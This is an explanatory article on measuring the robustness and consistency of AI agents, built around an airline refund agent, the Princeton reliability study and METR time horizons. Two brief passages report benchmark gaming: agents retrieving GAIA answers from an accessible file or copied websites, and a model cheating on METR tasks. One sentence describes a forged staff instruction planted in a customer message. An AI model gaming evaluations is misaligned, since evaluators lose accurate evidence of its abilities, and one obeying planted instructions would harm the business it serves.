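# Robustness of AI agents under distribution shift, ambiguous requests and noise

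## What robustness means for an AI agent

The robustness of an AI agent is how well its performance holds up when conditions change. An AI agent is a language model in a program that lets it call tools and take many steps towards a goal, such as fixing a software bug or settling a customer's complaint. Agents are used under different conditions from those in which developers train and test them. Customers phrase things in their own way, suppliers rename the fields in their databases, and servers time out. Any of these can cause an agent that passed its tests to fail, even if nobody has attacked it. Researchers study robustness by running the same task many times, changing tasks in controlled ways, and monitoring deployed agents for declining performance.

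The word "agent" has no settled meaning. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) contrast the definitions of two leading developers. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. Lassiter and Bent object that one label covers systems that need quite different tests, from a program that calls a single tool to one that pursues an objective over many steps. Robustness matters most in long tasks with real consequences, and one example of such a task can illustrate most of the terms.

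### A refund agent

Suppose an airline puts an agent in charge of refunds. The airline buys the language model from another company and builds the scaffold, which is the program that supplies the model's instructions, tools and memory, and the control loop that passes each tool's result back to the model. The tools look up a booking, fetch the fare rules, check whether a flight is operating and refund money to a card. A flexible ticket qualifies for a full refund at any time before departure. A basic ticket qualifies only if the passenger bought it within the past 24 hours or the airline cancelled the flight.

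A passenger asks an AI agent to cancel her Friday flight and refund her. The agent looks up her booking and finds a basic ticket bought nine days ago. It retrieves the rules, checks the flight's status, finds that the airline cancelled the flight this morning, refunds the full fare and tells her. This complete attempt at the task is called a run, and the ordered record of what the agent did and observed is the run's trajectory.

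The run succeeds if the booking and the payment end up as the rules require. The trajectory also matters, because a bad process can produce the right outcome. An agent that skipped the flight check and paid based on a guess would also have got this case right. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) count a correct answer reached through unsound reasoning as a failure, because they think reliability covers the process as well as the result.

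The example is close to real practice. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests agents partly on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service in which agents issue refunds and change bookings. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information its chatbot gave a passenger about bereavement fares.

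### How conditions change

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions of a system's training or testing and the conditions of its use. Statisticians write x for the input and y for the correct output. For the refund agent, x is everything it can see (the message, the booking record, the rules, the descriptions of its tools) and y is the correct decision. The probability of meeting a given pair factors in two ways:

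P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

The three classical kinds of shift correspond to changes in different factors.

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the correct decision for any given input stays the same. For example, the airline opens a route to Brazil and passengers begin to write in Portuguese, or the supplier of the booking system renames a field from "fare_class" to "fareType". Passengers are entitled to the same things as before, but the agent now works from inputs that were rare or absent in its tests.

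In *label shift*, the outcome frequencies P(y) change, but the requests that belong to each outcome look the same. Suppose an airline's agent decides correctly on 98% of requests that deserve a refusal and 80% of those that deserve a refund. If 30% of the test requests deserve a refund, its accuracy is 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.80, or 92.6%. If a storm then grounds the fleet and 80% of requests deserve a refund, accuracy drops to 83.6%, although the agent handles each type of request as well as before. In a quiet month, when only 10% deserve a refund, accuracy rises to 96.2%. Because a shift can leave performance unchanged or even improve it, a monitor that raises an alarm at every shift, rather than only at harmful shifts (those that lower performance), will waste much of its operators' time.

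*Concept shift*, or concept drift, is a change in the relation between input and correct output, P(y | x). For example, the airline extends its 24-hour window to 48 hours. A passenger who bought a basic ticket 30 hours ago sends the same request that another passenger in her position sent last month, but the agent should now grant it instead of refusing. An agent still using the old rule will wrongly refuse her and everyone else in her position.

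This last category is somewhat less distinct for agents. If the agent fetches the current rules during each run, the new policy is part of its input, so the change is one of input and a capable agent may cope without retraining. If the old rule is in the scaffold's instructions, or in habits the model learned in training, the relation itself has changed and the agent sees no sign of it. Real events also tend to mix the kinds of shift. The storm changes the share of valid claims, but it also brings angrier, hastier messages and, quite possibly, an emergency waiver of the fare rules.

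An ambiguous request permits several readings or leaves out something the task needs. "Cancel my flight" is ambiguous if the booking holds an outbound and a return flight. Ambiguity does not require a distribution shift, since the same request would have been just as ambiguous when the airline tested the agent. Noise means accidental errors, gaps or irrelevant material in what users or tools send, such as a mistyped booking code, a timeout or a duplicated record. A noisy request usually has one intended meaning, which the agent can recover by checking or trying again, whereas an ambiguous request requires the agent to ask for the missing fact. Ambiguity and noise can each contribute to a shift when they become more common in use than they were in testing.

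All of this is natural variation or accident, but a passenger who hides a forged staff instruction in her message to trigger a payment is attacking the agent. Testers can estimate how often ordinary variation occurs and sample from it, whereas an attacker searches for one input that works and repeats it. A good average score on typical cases therefore offers little protection against an attacker. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) has a separate taxonomy for attacks, and its November draft concentrates on attacks against agentic systems. Rabanser and colleagues measure only natural variation and incidental faults.

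### Equal accuracy, unequal trust

Accuracy is the share of runs that end correctly. Consistency is how similar an agent's outcomes, actions and costs are when it repeats the same task. An agent can be perfectly consistent and have zero accuracy if it fails in exactly the same way on every run.

Suppose the airline tests two agents on ten requests, running each request five times, and both agents succeed in 40 of their 50 runs (80%). Agent A succeeds in all five runs on eight of the requests and fails all five on the other two, both of which involve trips the passenger has partly flown. Agent B succeeds in four of the five runs on every request. The airline can send partly flown trips to its staff and let Agent A handle the rest, where it made no errors in the test. It can't do the same with Agent B, whose failures were spread evenly across all ten requests.

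The same Princeton group makes this point to the US government in *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). The researchers give the example of an airline agent that approves a refund in three of five identical attempts and denies it in the other two. They regard this as a security weakness, since the airline is enforcing its policy unevenly, and as a legal liability. They also cite New York City's official chatbot, which gave differing and incorrect answers to ten journalists who asked it the same question.

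Consistency has no value by itself, though, since an agent that refuses every refund is perfectly consistent. Agent A deserves more trust than Agent B only once somebody has spotted the pattern in its failures. Until then, Agent A fails every passenger with a partly flown trip, even if they ask again, whereas a passenger whom Agent B fails might well succeed on a second try.

Measuring robustness requires comparing an agent's results across different conditions, which a test under fixed conditions cannot do. Suppose Agent C's results match Agent A's on every run until the supplier renames its field. A's accuracy then falls from 80% to 78%, while C's falls to 50%. Before the change, the airline had no evidence to distinguish the two agents. Reliability is broader than robustness and also includes consistency and predictable failure. By the standard of predictable failure, an agent that recognises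 a case it cannot settle and passes it to a person has behaved reliably, and Pan and colleagues would score this as a success.

### Robustness in standards and law

A benchmark result is evidence of how an agent performs under the benchmark's conditions. Anyone who trusts the agent with live customers is extrapolating from that result to other conditions, and robustness would justify the extrapolation. This is the main reason official lists of what makes AI trustworthy include robustness. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the agency's AI Risk Management Framework, places robustness under "valid and reliable", which the framework treats as the basis for the other characteristics, including safety, security, transparency and fairness.

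NIST takes its definitions from a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022. It defines accuracy as the closeness of results to "the true values or the values accepted as being true", and reliability as the ability of an item "to perform as required, without failure", over a given time and under given conditions. A robust system can "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". This definition of robustness sets no minimum level of performance, so an agent that refuses every user would qualify. It also doesn't specify the circumstances, and a claim of robustness means little until someone lists them. Pan and colleagues address this second problem by requiring every reliability claim to come with a definition of failure, a stated operating envelope and documented evidence. The evidence expires when the model, prompts or tools change in ways that matter.

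NIST goes further than the ISO/IEC wording, saying that a robust system should also limit harm to people when it operates in an unexpected setting. For the refund agent, that means stopping when it can't read a booking record instead of guessing. NIST also warns that accuracy and robustness can be in tension.

Sources use the term "reliability" differently. NIST lists safety as a separate characteristic and discusses robustness alongside reliability, while the Princeton researchers treat both robustness and safety as parts of reliability. A reliability score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

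NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* is voluntary, and the agency is now revising it. *Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, legally requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. Paragraph 4 requires them to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", whether these occur in the system or in its surroundings, and mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. A separate paragraph covers deliberate attacks. The article sets no threshold or test and leaves the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

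As of December 2026, Article 15 does not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since July, applies it from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses in listed areas such as hiring and border control, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Most systems on the market by then will be covered only if their designs change significantly afterwards. Public authorities' high-risk systems must comply by August 2030 even if their designs do not change.

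Article 15 may never apply to the refund agent. The European Commission's examples of high-risk uses include credit scoring, exam marking and sorting job applications, but not airline refunds. Under the Omnibus, a system meant solely for user assistance, service efficiency or convenience performs no safety function, which closes one route into the high-risk class. Some doubt remains because the Commission's guidelines on classification were still a draft in May 2026. The transparency rules do apply, and they require the airline to make passengers aware that they are dealing with a machine. They took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. For now, the consistency of the agent's answers is a matter for the airline and whatever other law governs its dealings with passengers.

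### What safety-critical engineering demands

Aviation, nuclear power and car making have long experience of systems that perform excellently on average but whose rare failures kill people, and their standards require much more than a high average. As the Princeton University researchers summarise, the aviation software standard DO-178C requires deterministic behaviour, with extensive testing to confirm that the same conditions produce the same output, and a reactor's protection system must respond identically every time conditions require a shutdown. Testing aircraft sensors at extreme temperatures and under turbulence and vibration is the counterpart of testing an agent's robustness.

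The car industry's standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" covers failures in which every component works as designed but the system still does something unsafe. AI agents often fail this way too. For example, an agent refunds a passenger, but the confirmation arrives too late, so the agent reasonably tries again and pays the passenger twice.

Nuclear engineers also separate how often a failure happens from how bad it is, and multiply the two to measure risk. If one refund in 100 goes wrong by €20, the expected loss is 20 cents per request. If one in 10,000 goes wrong by €50,000, the expected loss is €5 per request, which is 25 times as much even though the error is a hundred times rarer. An accuracy score reflects only how often errors happen, so the more frequent error lowers it more.

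Rabanser and colleagues draw four dimensions of agent reliability from these practices. Consistency is repeatable behaviour under identical conditions, and robustness is stable performance when conditions change. Predictability is the agent's ability to recognise when it is likely to fail. They define safety narrowly, as limited harm when a failure occurs. They argue that the four dimensions recur independently across safety-critical fields and do not depend on raw capability, but acknowledge that there are other possible ways to divide reliability.

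The analogy is imperfect because engineers can specify what a flight controller must do in each state and make it do exactly that, but they have no such guarantee with a language model. Much of the model's variation is harmless, such as differently worded confirmations of the same refund. The refund agent must still reach the same decision and pay the same amount in identical cases. In work that auditors must inspect, it may also have to follow the same sequence of steps, though the Princeton researchers accept that this can be undesirable in open-ended creative work.

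How reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether a person approves its decisions. An agent that is right 90% of the time can be a useful assistant if a person approves each decision. Without that approval, an airline using the agent to handle 1,000 requests a day would make 100 wrong decisions daily. For autonomous work in critical infrastructure, the Princeton researchers expect the requirement to lie between 99.9% and 99.999%. At the airline's volume, 99.9% would mean one wrong decision a day, and 99.999% would mean one every 100 days.

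## Measuring consistency across repeated runs

One successful run shows that an agent can complete a task, but not how often it would do so. Testers therefore repeat the task and report one of two success rates. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

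pass^k = p^k

If an agent has a 0.75 chance of success on each of four independent runs, its pass@4 (the chance that at least one run succeeds) is 0.996 and its pass^4 (the chance that all four succeed) is 0.32, so the same agent can look nearly perfect or rather poor depending on which figure its developer publishes.

pass@k suits work where failed attempts cost little and somebody can recognise a good one, such as a programmer who asks for four patches and keeps the one that passes the tests. An airline can't issue four refunds and keep the right one. If four passengers with identical tickets write in about the same cancelled flight, pass^4 is the chance that all four get their money. The creators of τ-bench used pass^k in 2024 to test customer-service agents.

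### Estimating pass^k from a few runs

Testers don't know p and have to estimate it from a limited number of runs. For c successes in n runs, the unbiased estimators are

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The first formula is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. Suppose the refund agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs. There are 70 ways to pick four of the eight runs and 15 ways to pick four of the six successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 15/70, or 0.21.

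Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power overestimates pass^4 on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the result by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it. For the observed rate of 0.75, this method gives 0.75^4, or 0.32. If an agent's true success rate is 0.5, its true pass^4 is 0.0625, but over many eight-run tests the method would give an average of 0.112, nearly double the true value.

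The unbiased estimator needs at least k runs, and it is very noisy for a single task when the number of runs is close to k. With five runs, an estimate of pass^4 can only be 0, 0.2 or 1. Testers get a usable figure by averaging the estimates over many tasks. They should not average the success rates first and then raise the average to the kth power, because that hides the difference between an agent that fails on the same few tasks and one that could fail on any task.

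### Consistent outcomes

Agents A and B, the two refund agents with 80% accuracy, differ in this way. If Agent A solves the same eight out of ten tasks every time, its pass^4 is 0.80. If Agent B has an 80% chance of success on every task, its pass^4 is 0.8^4, or 0.41. Agent B scores higher on pass@4, at 0.998 compared with 0.80 for Agent A, because it almost always solves a task at least once in four tries.

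The Princeton researchers wanted a measure of consistency that doesn't simply reward accuracy. For each task t, Rabanser and colleagues take the share of successful runs, p̂, and compute

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

The score for a task is 1 if every run has the same outcome and 0 if the runs split evenly. It equals twice the probability that two runs agree, minus 1. Agent B succeeds on 80% of runs, so two runs both succeed with probability 0.64 and both fail with probability 0.04. They agree with probability 0.68, which gives a score of 2 × 0.68 − 1 = 0.36, the same as (2 × 0.8 − 1)². Agent A scores 1 because its runs always agree.

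An agent that always fails also has an outcome consistency of 1. On the Princeton group's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, part of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the least accurate of 15 agents succeeds 16.7% of the time but has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, 0.80. An agent with 50.3% accuracy has the lowest, 0.55. Outcome consistency therefore means little without accuracy. pass^k gives an agent that always fails a 0, but a middling score can reflect either inconsistency or lack of ability.

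Using few runs inflates this score too. If an agent succeeds on half its runs at random, its true score is 0, but five runs can't split evenly, and the average score over many five-run tests would be 0.20. For Agent B, the average would be 0.49 instead of 0.36. The Princeton group accepts this inflation because it wants to describe the runs it observed rather than estimate what an unlimited number would show. Comparisons between agents are fair only if testers used the same number of runs for each.

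The formula in the group's preprint had a worse problem. It divided one estimate of variance by another that was always smaller unless all the runs agreed, so the score came out negative and the software replaced it with 0. A task with four successes in five runs scored 0, the same as one with an almost even split, and the measure amounted to the share of tasks with unanimous results. Four readers independently spotted the mistake. When Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan announced the preprint in *New Paper*, they gave a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency. That range comes from the old formula, so it isn't comparable with current figures.

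### Consistent actions and costs

Two runs can reach the same outcome through different actions, or through the same actions in a different order. The Princeton study measures this variation in two ways, one that ignores order and one that accounts for it.

*Distributional trajectory consistency* compares how often each type of action occurs. For every pair of runs it takes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of proportions P and Q:

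JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where M = (P + Q)/2 and D(P‖M) = Σ P log₂(P/M)

The divergence is 0 for identical proportions and 1 for proportions with nothing in common. The score is 1 minus the average divergence over all pairs.

*Sequential trajectory consistency* compares the order of actions using the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. Each distance is divided by the length of the longer sequence, and the score is 1 minus the average of the results. According to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Methodology*, both measures cover only successful runs, because failed runs may differ for unrelated reasons.

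Suppose the refund agent looks up a booking, fetches the rules, checks the flight and pays. In another run it checks the flight before it fetches the rules. The proportions are identical, so distributional consistency is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two substitutions out of four actions, so sequential consistency is 0.5. Now compare the original run with one that skips the flight check and pays on a guess. Distributional consistency is 0.86 and sequential consistency is 0.75. The sequential score is thus higher for a dangerous omission than for a harmless swap, and an auditor who relied on it alone would look into the wrong run. (The methodology page takes the square root of the divergence, which would lower 0.86 to 0.63, so it matters which version a published score uses.)

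Both measures also miss differences in what the agent passes to its tools, because a refund of €120 and a refund of €210 count as the same type of action. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured tool names and arguments separately. It ran six models ten times each on 19 short office tasks, with simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input. Average similarity between runs was 0.87 for sequences of tool names and 0.69 for arguments. The real gap is probably somewhat smaller, because the argument score falls to 0 whenever two runs call different tools at the same step, which counts some disagreements about tools twice. Many of the differences were in search queries, date formats and the phrasing of messages. Fewer than 5% of final replies matched word for word, so a test that compares the text of replies would find inconsistency nearly everywhere.

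*Resource consistency* covers costs such as money, time and calls to tools. For each resource it takes the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), averages these over the resources, and computes

resource consistency = exp(−average coefficient of variation)

If five identical requests cost the airline 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6 cents, the coefficient is 0.13 and the score is 0.88. If they cost 4, 4, 5, 5 and 22 cents, the coefficient is 0.88 and the score is 0.42. The paper says this score covers only successful runs, but the methodology page includes failures. The two versions could give very different scores for an agent that spends heavily before giving up.

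The overall consistency score gives equal weight to outcomes, trajectories and resources, with the two trajectory measures averaged first.

### Why identical runs differ

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks something other than the most probable token. Yagubyan used a temperature of 1.0, a common default at which output is expected to vary between runs. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so the same input should produce the same output.

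A model often doesn't compute exactly the same probabilities when given the same request, because computers round numbers. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, adding 1 to 10^16 and then subtracting 10^16 gives 0, since the 1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A model's probabilities depend on an enormous number of additions, whose order can vary with the scheduling of parallel operations on the chip. Providers also process requests from many customers together in batches, and the size of a batch can change how the chip divides up its sums. The same request can therefore produce slightly different probabilities at a busy hour than at a quiet one.

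These rounding differences are tiny and usually change nothing, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one is selected. Later tokens depend on that selection, so one different word early in a plan can lead to a different tool call, result and decision.

Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, so that they measured only the variation that remained. They kept the provider's defaults for reasoning models, which don't let users set a temperature. They warn that their scores may overestimate the consistency of agents whose developers use a higher temperature to get the best accuracy. Some variation also comes from outside the model. For example, a live web page may change between an agent's first and second runs.

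### What the Princeton study found

The study's final version, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released from early 2024 to mid-2026. The researchers tested them on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and reasoning over several steps. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, because earlier work had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys. Each agent attempted each task five times, with one scaffold for each benchmark.

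The main finding is that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases, while reliability rose only a little. Reliability here is the average of three scores: consistency, robustness to altered conditions, and how well the agent's stated confidence predicts its success. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

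The two scales are not directly comparable, since even the worst agent on the dashboard has a reliability score of 0.69. Still, the component scores support the finding for consistency. Between the least accurate agent and the most accurate, accuracy rises from 16.7% to 80.0% and reliability from 0.69 to 0.85. About four-fifths of the gain in reliability comes from the confidence score, which rises from 0.43 to 0.81, while consistency rises only from 0.72 to 0.77.

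All 15 agents were also more consistent in which actions they chose (distributional consistency, averaging about 0.84) than in the order they took them (sequential consistency, about 0.70). Rabanser and colleagues see this as a limitation in planning, but that reading is too harsh for some tasks, because the order of two look-ups may make no difference. Yagubyan's figure for sequences, 0.87, may be higher because most of his tasks needed only a few tool calls, which left less room for reordering.

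Costs were less predictable on GAIA than on τ-bench, and for most models they were even less predictable on the harder questions. Gemini models and many Claude models took far more actions on these questions.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs. Another explanation for outcome consistency is that weak models fail the same tasks every time, which the formula counts as consistent. The researchers use this explanation for why some models became more consistent on the hardest GAIA questions. Comparing large and small models only on tasks that both can sometimes solve would help separate the two explanations.

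The study is also limited by its use of 26 τ-bench tasks, which makes each task worth almost four percentage points of accuracy. During the study, the researchers found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file in a folder they could access or from websites that hosted copies. Looking up answers this way makes an agent accurate and consistent on the benchmark, but doesn't help it with customers' tasks. The final version of the study blocks the routes the researchers found.

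In late November 2026 the dashboard still listed the same 15 agents, the newest being GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. It is unclear whether the finding holds for later models.

### How errors accumulate on long tasks

An agent that completes each step correctly 95% of the time will complete 20 steps in a row only 36% of the time, if every error is fatal. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, turned this reasoning into a model of long tasks. He used data from METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI agents on software tasks and records how long skilled people take to do them. Suppose an agent has a constant chance of failing, or constant hazard, for each minute of work that the task would take a person. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

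S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

where T₅₀ is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. This is the formula for radioactive decay, with T₅₀ as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds on half of all two-hour tasks succeeds on a quarter of four-hour tasks. The length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times T₅₀. For 99% success the fraction is about 1/70.

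METR calls these lengths time horizons. They measure the difficulty of a task in human working time, and an agent usually finishes much faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation makes six runs at each task, fits a logistic curve of success against human time, and reads off where the curve crosses 50% and 80%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* collects the figures from METR's data file as of October 2026:

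| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

If the hazard were constant, a model's 50% horizon would be 3.1 times its 80% horizon, but the ratio is higher for all six models. It was already higher in METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which put 80% horizons at roughly a fifth of 50% horizons.

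Ord has since given up the constant hazard. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter s:

S(t) = exp(−(λt)^s)

If the shape parameter s is 1, the hazard is constant, and if s is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord reports that s was significantly below 1 for every model, generally around 0.6, which convinced him that the hazard does fall. An s of 0.6 implies a ratio of 6.6 between the two horizons, which is much closer to the table.

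This matters most for very reliable work. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a constant hazard implies a 99% horizon of about ten minutes, while the Weibull curve with s = 0.6 implies 37 seconds. METR's own type of curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord notes that it predicts a 99% horizon 20 times as long. There isn't enough data to tell which is right. METR publishes no 99% horizon, partly because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one.

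A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a falling hazard even if agents don't make fewer mistakes as they settle into a task. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of ten hours. Most of the early failures occur on the first kind, so the surviving runs are increasingly those on easier tasks, and the overall hazard falls even though it is constant within every task. Ord pointed out this possibility in his original paper.

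METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that success rates vary widely between tasks of similar length. The model's 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate at a given length therefore doesn't mean an even chance of success on each task, and a wide gap between the two horizons doesn't show that an agent is inconsistent. Agent A could also have a wide gap if its two impossible tasks were long.

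Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take 30, then rises steadily again for longer tasks. The risk of failure per human minute therefore can't be constant between two and 30 minutes, and a 99% horizon depends on reliability on short tasks.

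METR considers time-horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and only five of its 228 tasks take people that long. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, ranges from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scores the runs in which the model cheated. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

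### Does greater capability make consistency redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that separate measures of consistency become pointless only when accuracy is perfect, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. Below that limit, two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways, as Agents A and B do. Current agents are well short of perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve.

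An agent with accuracy a must have an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)², so the score can range from 0.36 to 1 at 80% accuracy but only from 0.96 to 1 at 99%. By this measure, the objection is nearly right well before accuracy is perfect. But two agents with 99% accuracy can still differ in a way that an airline receiving the same kind of request 100 times a day would notice. An agent that always fails on one task in 100 and never on the others has a pass^100 of 0.99, while an agent with a 1% chance of failure on every task has a pass^100 of 0.37.

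The Princeton researchers concede in *New Paper* that some users may tolerate unpredictable errors 1% of the time. They would not accept this in high-stakes autonomous work, where they want reliability of 99.9% or more, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track for that. They expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%, so they don't believe a straight-line extrapolation of their results, which would reach perfect reliability in about three years.

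METR's data allow a rough check on that expectation. According to Metavert, the 50% horizon in METR's current fit doubles about every 129 days. If that continues and the hazard is constant, cutting the failure rate on a fixed task to a tenth takes about 14 months. With a Weibull shape of 0.6, it takes nearly two years. METR's estimate of the doubling time is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the assumptions about human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while systematic errors in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

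On these figures, agents become more reliable as they become more capable, and each additional nine of reliability takes roughly the same gain in capability. An agent that now succeeds on 90% of a fixed set of tasks would reach 99.9% in two to four years. The estimate applies only while the tasks stay the same. Companies tend to give better agents longer and harder work, on which the failure rate starts high again.

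## Testing agents with reworded tasks and changed interfaces

Testers measure robustness with perturbations, which are controlled changes to a task or its environment that should leave the correct result as it was.

### A perturbation test step by step

For the passenger whose Friday flight the airline cancelled, the correct end state is a cancelled booking and a full refund to her card. A tester first changes the task, for example by rewriting her message as "pls cancel friday + refund, thx", and then checks that the correct end state is still the same. This rewrite passes the check, but "Get me off the Friday flight" would fail because she might be asking for a later flight. The tester then runs the original and changed versions several times each with the same model, scaffold and settings, does the same for the other tasks in the set, and compares the results.

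Researchers can easily do too little to check that a reworded task keeps its meaning. In the Princeton study, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task. They told it to keep all the information, and their software removed stray formatting and any version under ten characters. They describe no further check of the meaning, and some of their example rewordings change it. One question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and a rewording names both France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country or its capital. In another, a traveller's three checked bags become three bags she has "with me", which could include hand luggage.

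Changes to an interface need the same care. The harshest setting in the Princeton protocol shortens "basic_economy" to "Y", but in airline booking codes Y usually means full-fare economy. An agent that knew the convention might apply the wrong refund rules, and the test would count this as a lack of robustness. (The published results use a milder setting.)

### Why testers compare end states

Perturbation testing is a form of metamorphic testing, which software engineers developed for programs whose correct output is hard to establish. The tester states a relation that must hold between the outputs for related inputs, then checks that relation instead of comparing each output with an answer key. For example, if every road is two-way, a route planner should find the same shortest distance from A to B as from B to A, and the tester can check this without knowing the correct distance.

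For the refund agent, one such relation is that rewording a request must not change the payment. If one version gets a refund and the other doesn't, the tester knows that at least one result is wrong without working out the right answer. Under other relations, the result should change. Doubling the fare should double the refund, and moving the purchase from nine days ago to 12 hours ago should turn a refusal into a refund. Testers need both kinds because an agent that refuses every request passes every test in which the result should stay the same.

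τ-bench compares the final state of the database with a target state. Comparing the text of the agent's replies would not work, because even identical runs rarely produce identical wording, as Yagubyan found, and a reply can announce a refund that the agent never issued. GAIA, whose tasks are questions, compares a short final answer with a key and allows only minor differences in format.

### What the robustness ratio hides

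The Princeton researchers summarise each test in one number:

robustness ratio = min(perturbed accuracy / baseline accuracy, 1)

Dividing an agent's success rate on reworded tasks by its rate on the originals shows the net change, but not how many individual outcomes changed. An agent that succeeds on 80% of the original tasks and 72% of the reworded ones has a ratio of 0.9. If rewording 100 tasks instead turns 10 successes into failures and 10 failures into successes, the success rate stays at 80% and the ratio is 1, although 20 outcomes have changed.

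The cap at 1 also biases the ratio downward, because chance can pull it below 1 but never above. If an agent has an 80% chance of success on each of 100 tasks and the rewording makes no difference, the ratio from one run of each version would still average about 0.97. The ratio is also a poor measure for highly accurate agents. If accuracy falls from 99% to 98%, the ratio is still 0.99 even though failures have doubled.

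The remedy is to count flips task by task. If b of n tasks go from success to failure and c go from failure to success, then

loss rate = b/n

gain rate = c/n

flip rate = (b + c)/n

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, can then show whether the flips go significantly more often in one direction. If the change has no net effect, each flip is equally likely to be a loss or a gain. Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on 100 tasks, with 15 losses and 5 gains. If there were no net effect, a split at least that uneven would have a probability of about 4%. For a test that compared only the two accuracies, the corresponding probability would be about 10%, so pairing gives stronger evidence from the same runs.

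McNemar's test detects no difference between two versions of the tasks if 10 tasks flip from success to failure and 10 flip from failure to success. To judge whether 20 flips are a lot, testers need to know how many occur when they rerun the original tasks. Agent A, which always succeeds on the same tasks, would have none, so 20 flips would be alarming. Agent B, which has an 80% chance of success on every task, would average 32 flips per 100 tasks between two identical runs, so 20 would be fewer than expected from repetition alone. The useful figure is the flip rate between versions minus the flip rate between repeats, which requires at least two runs of the original tasks.

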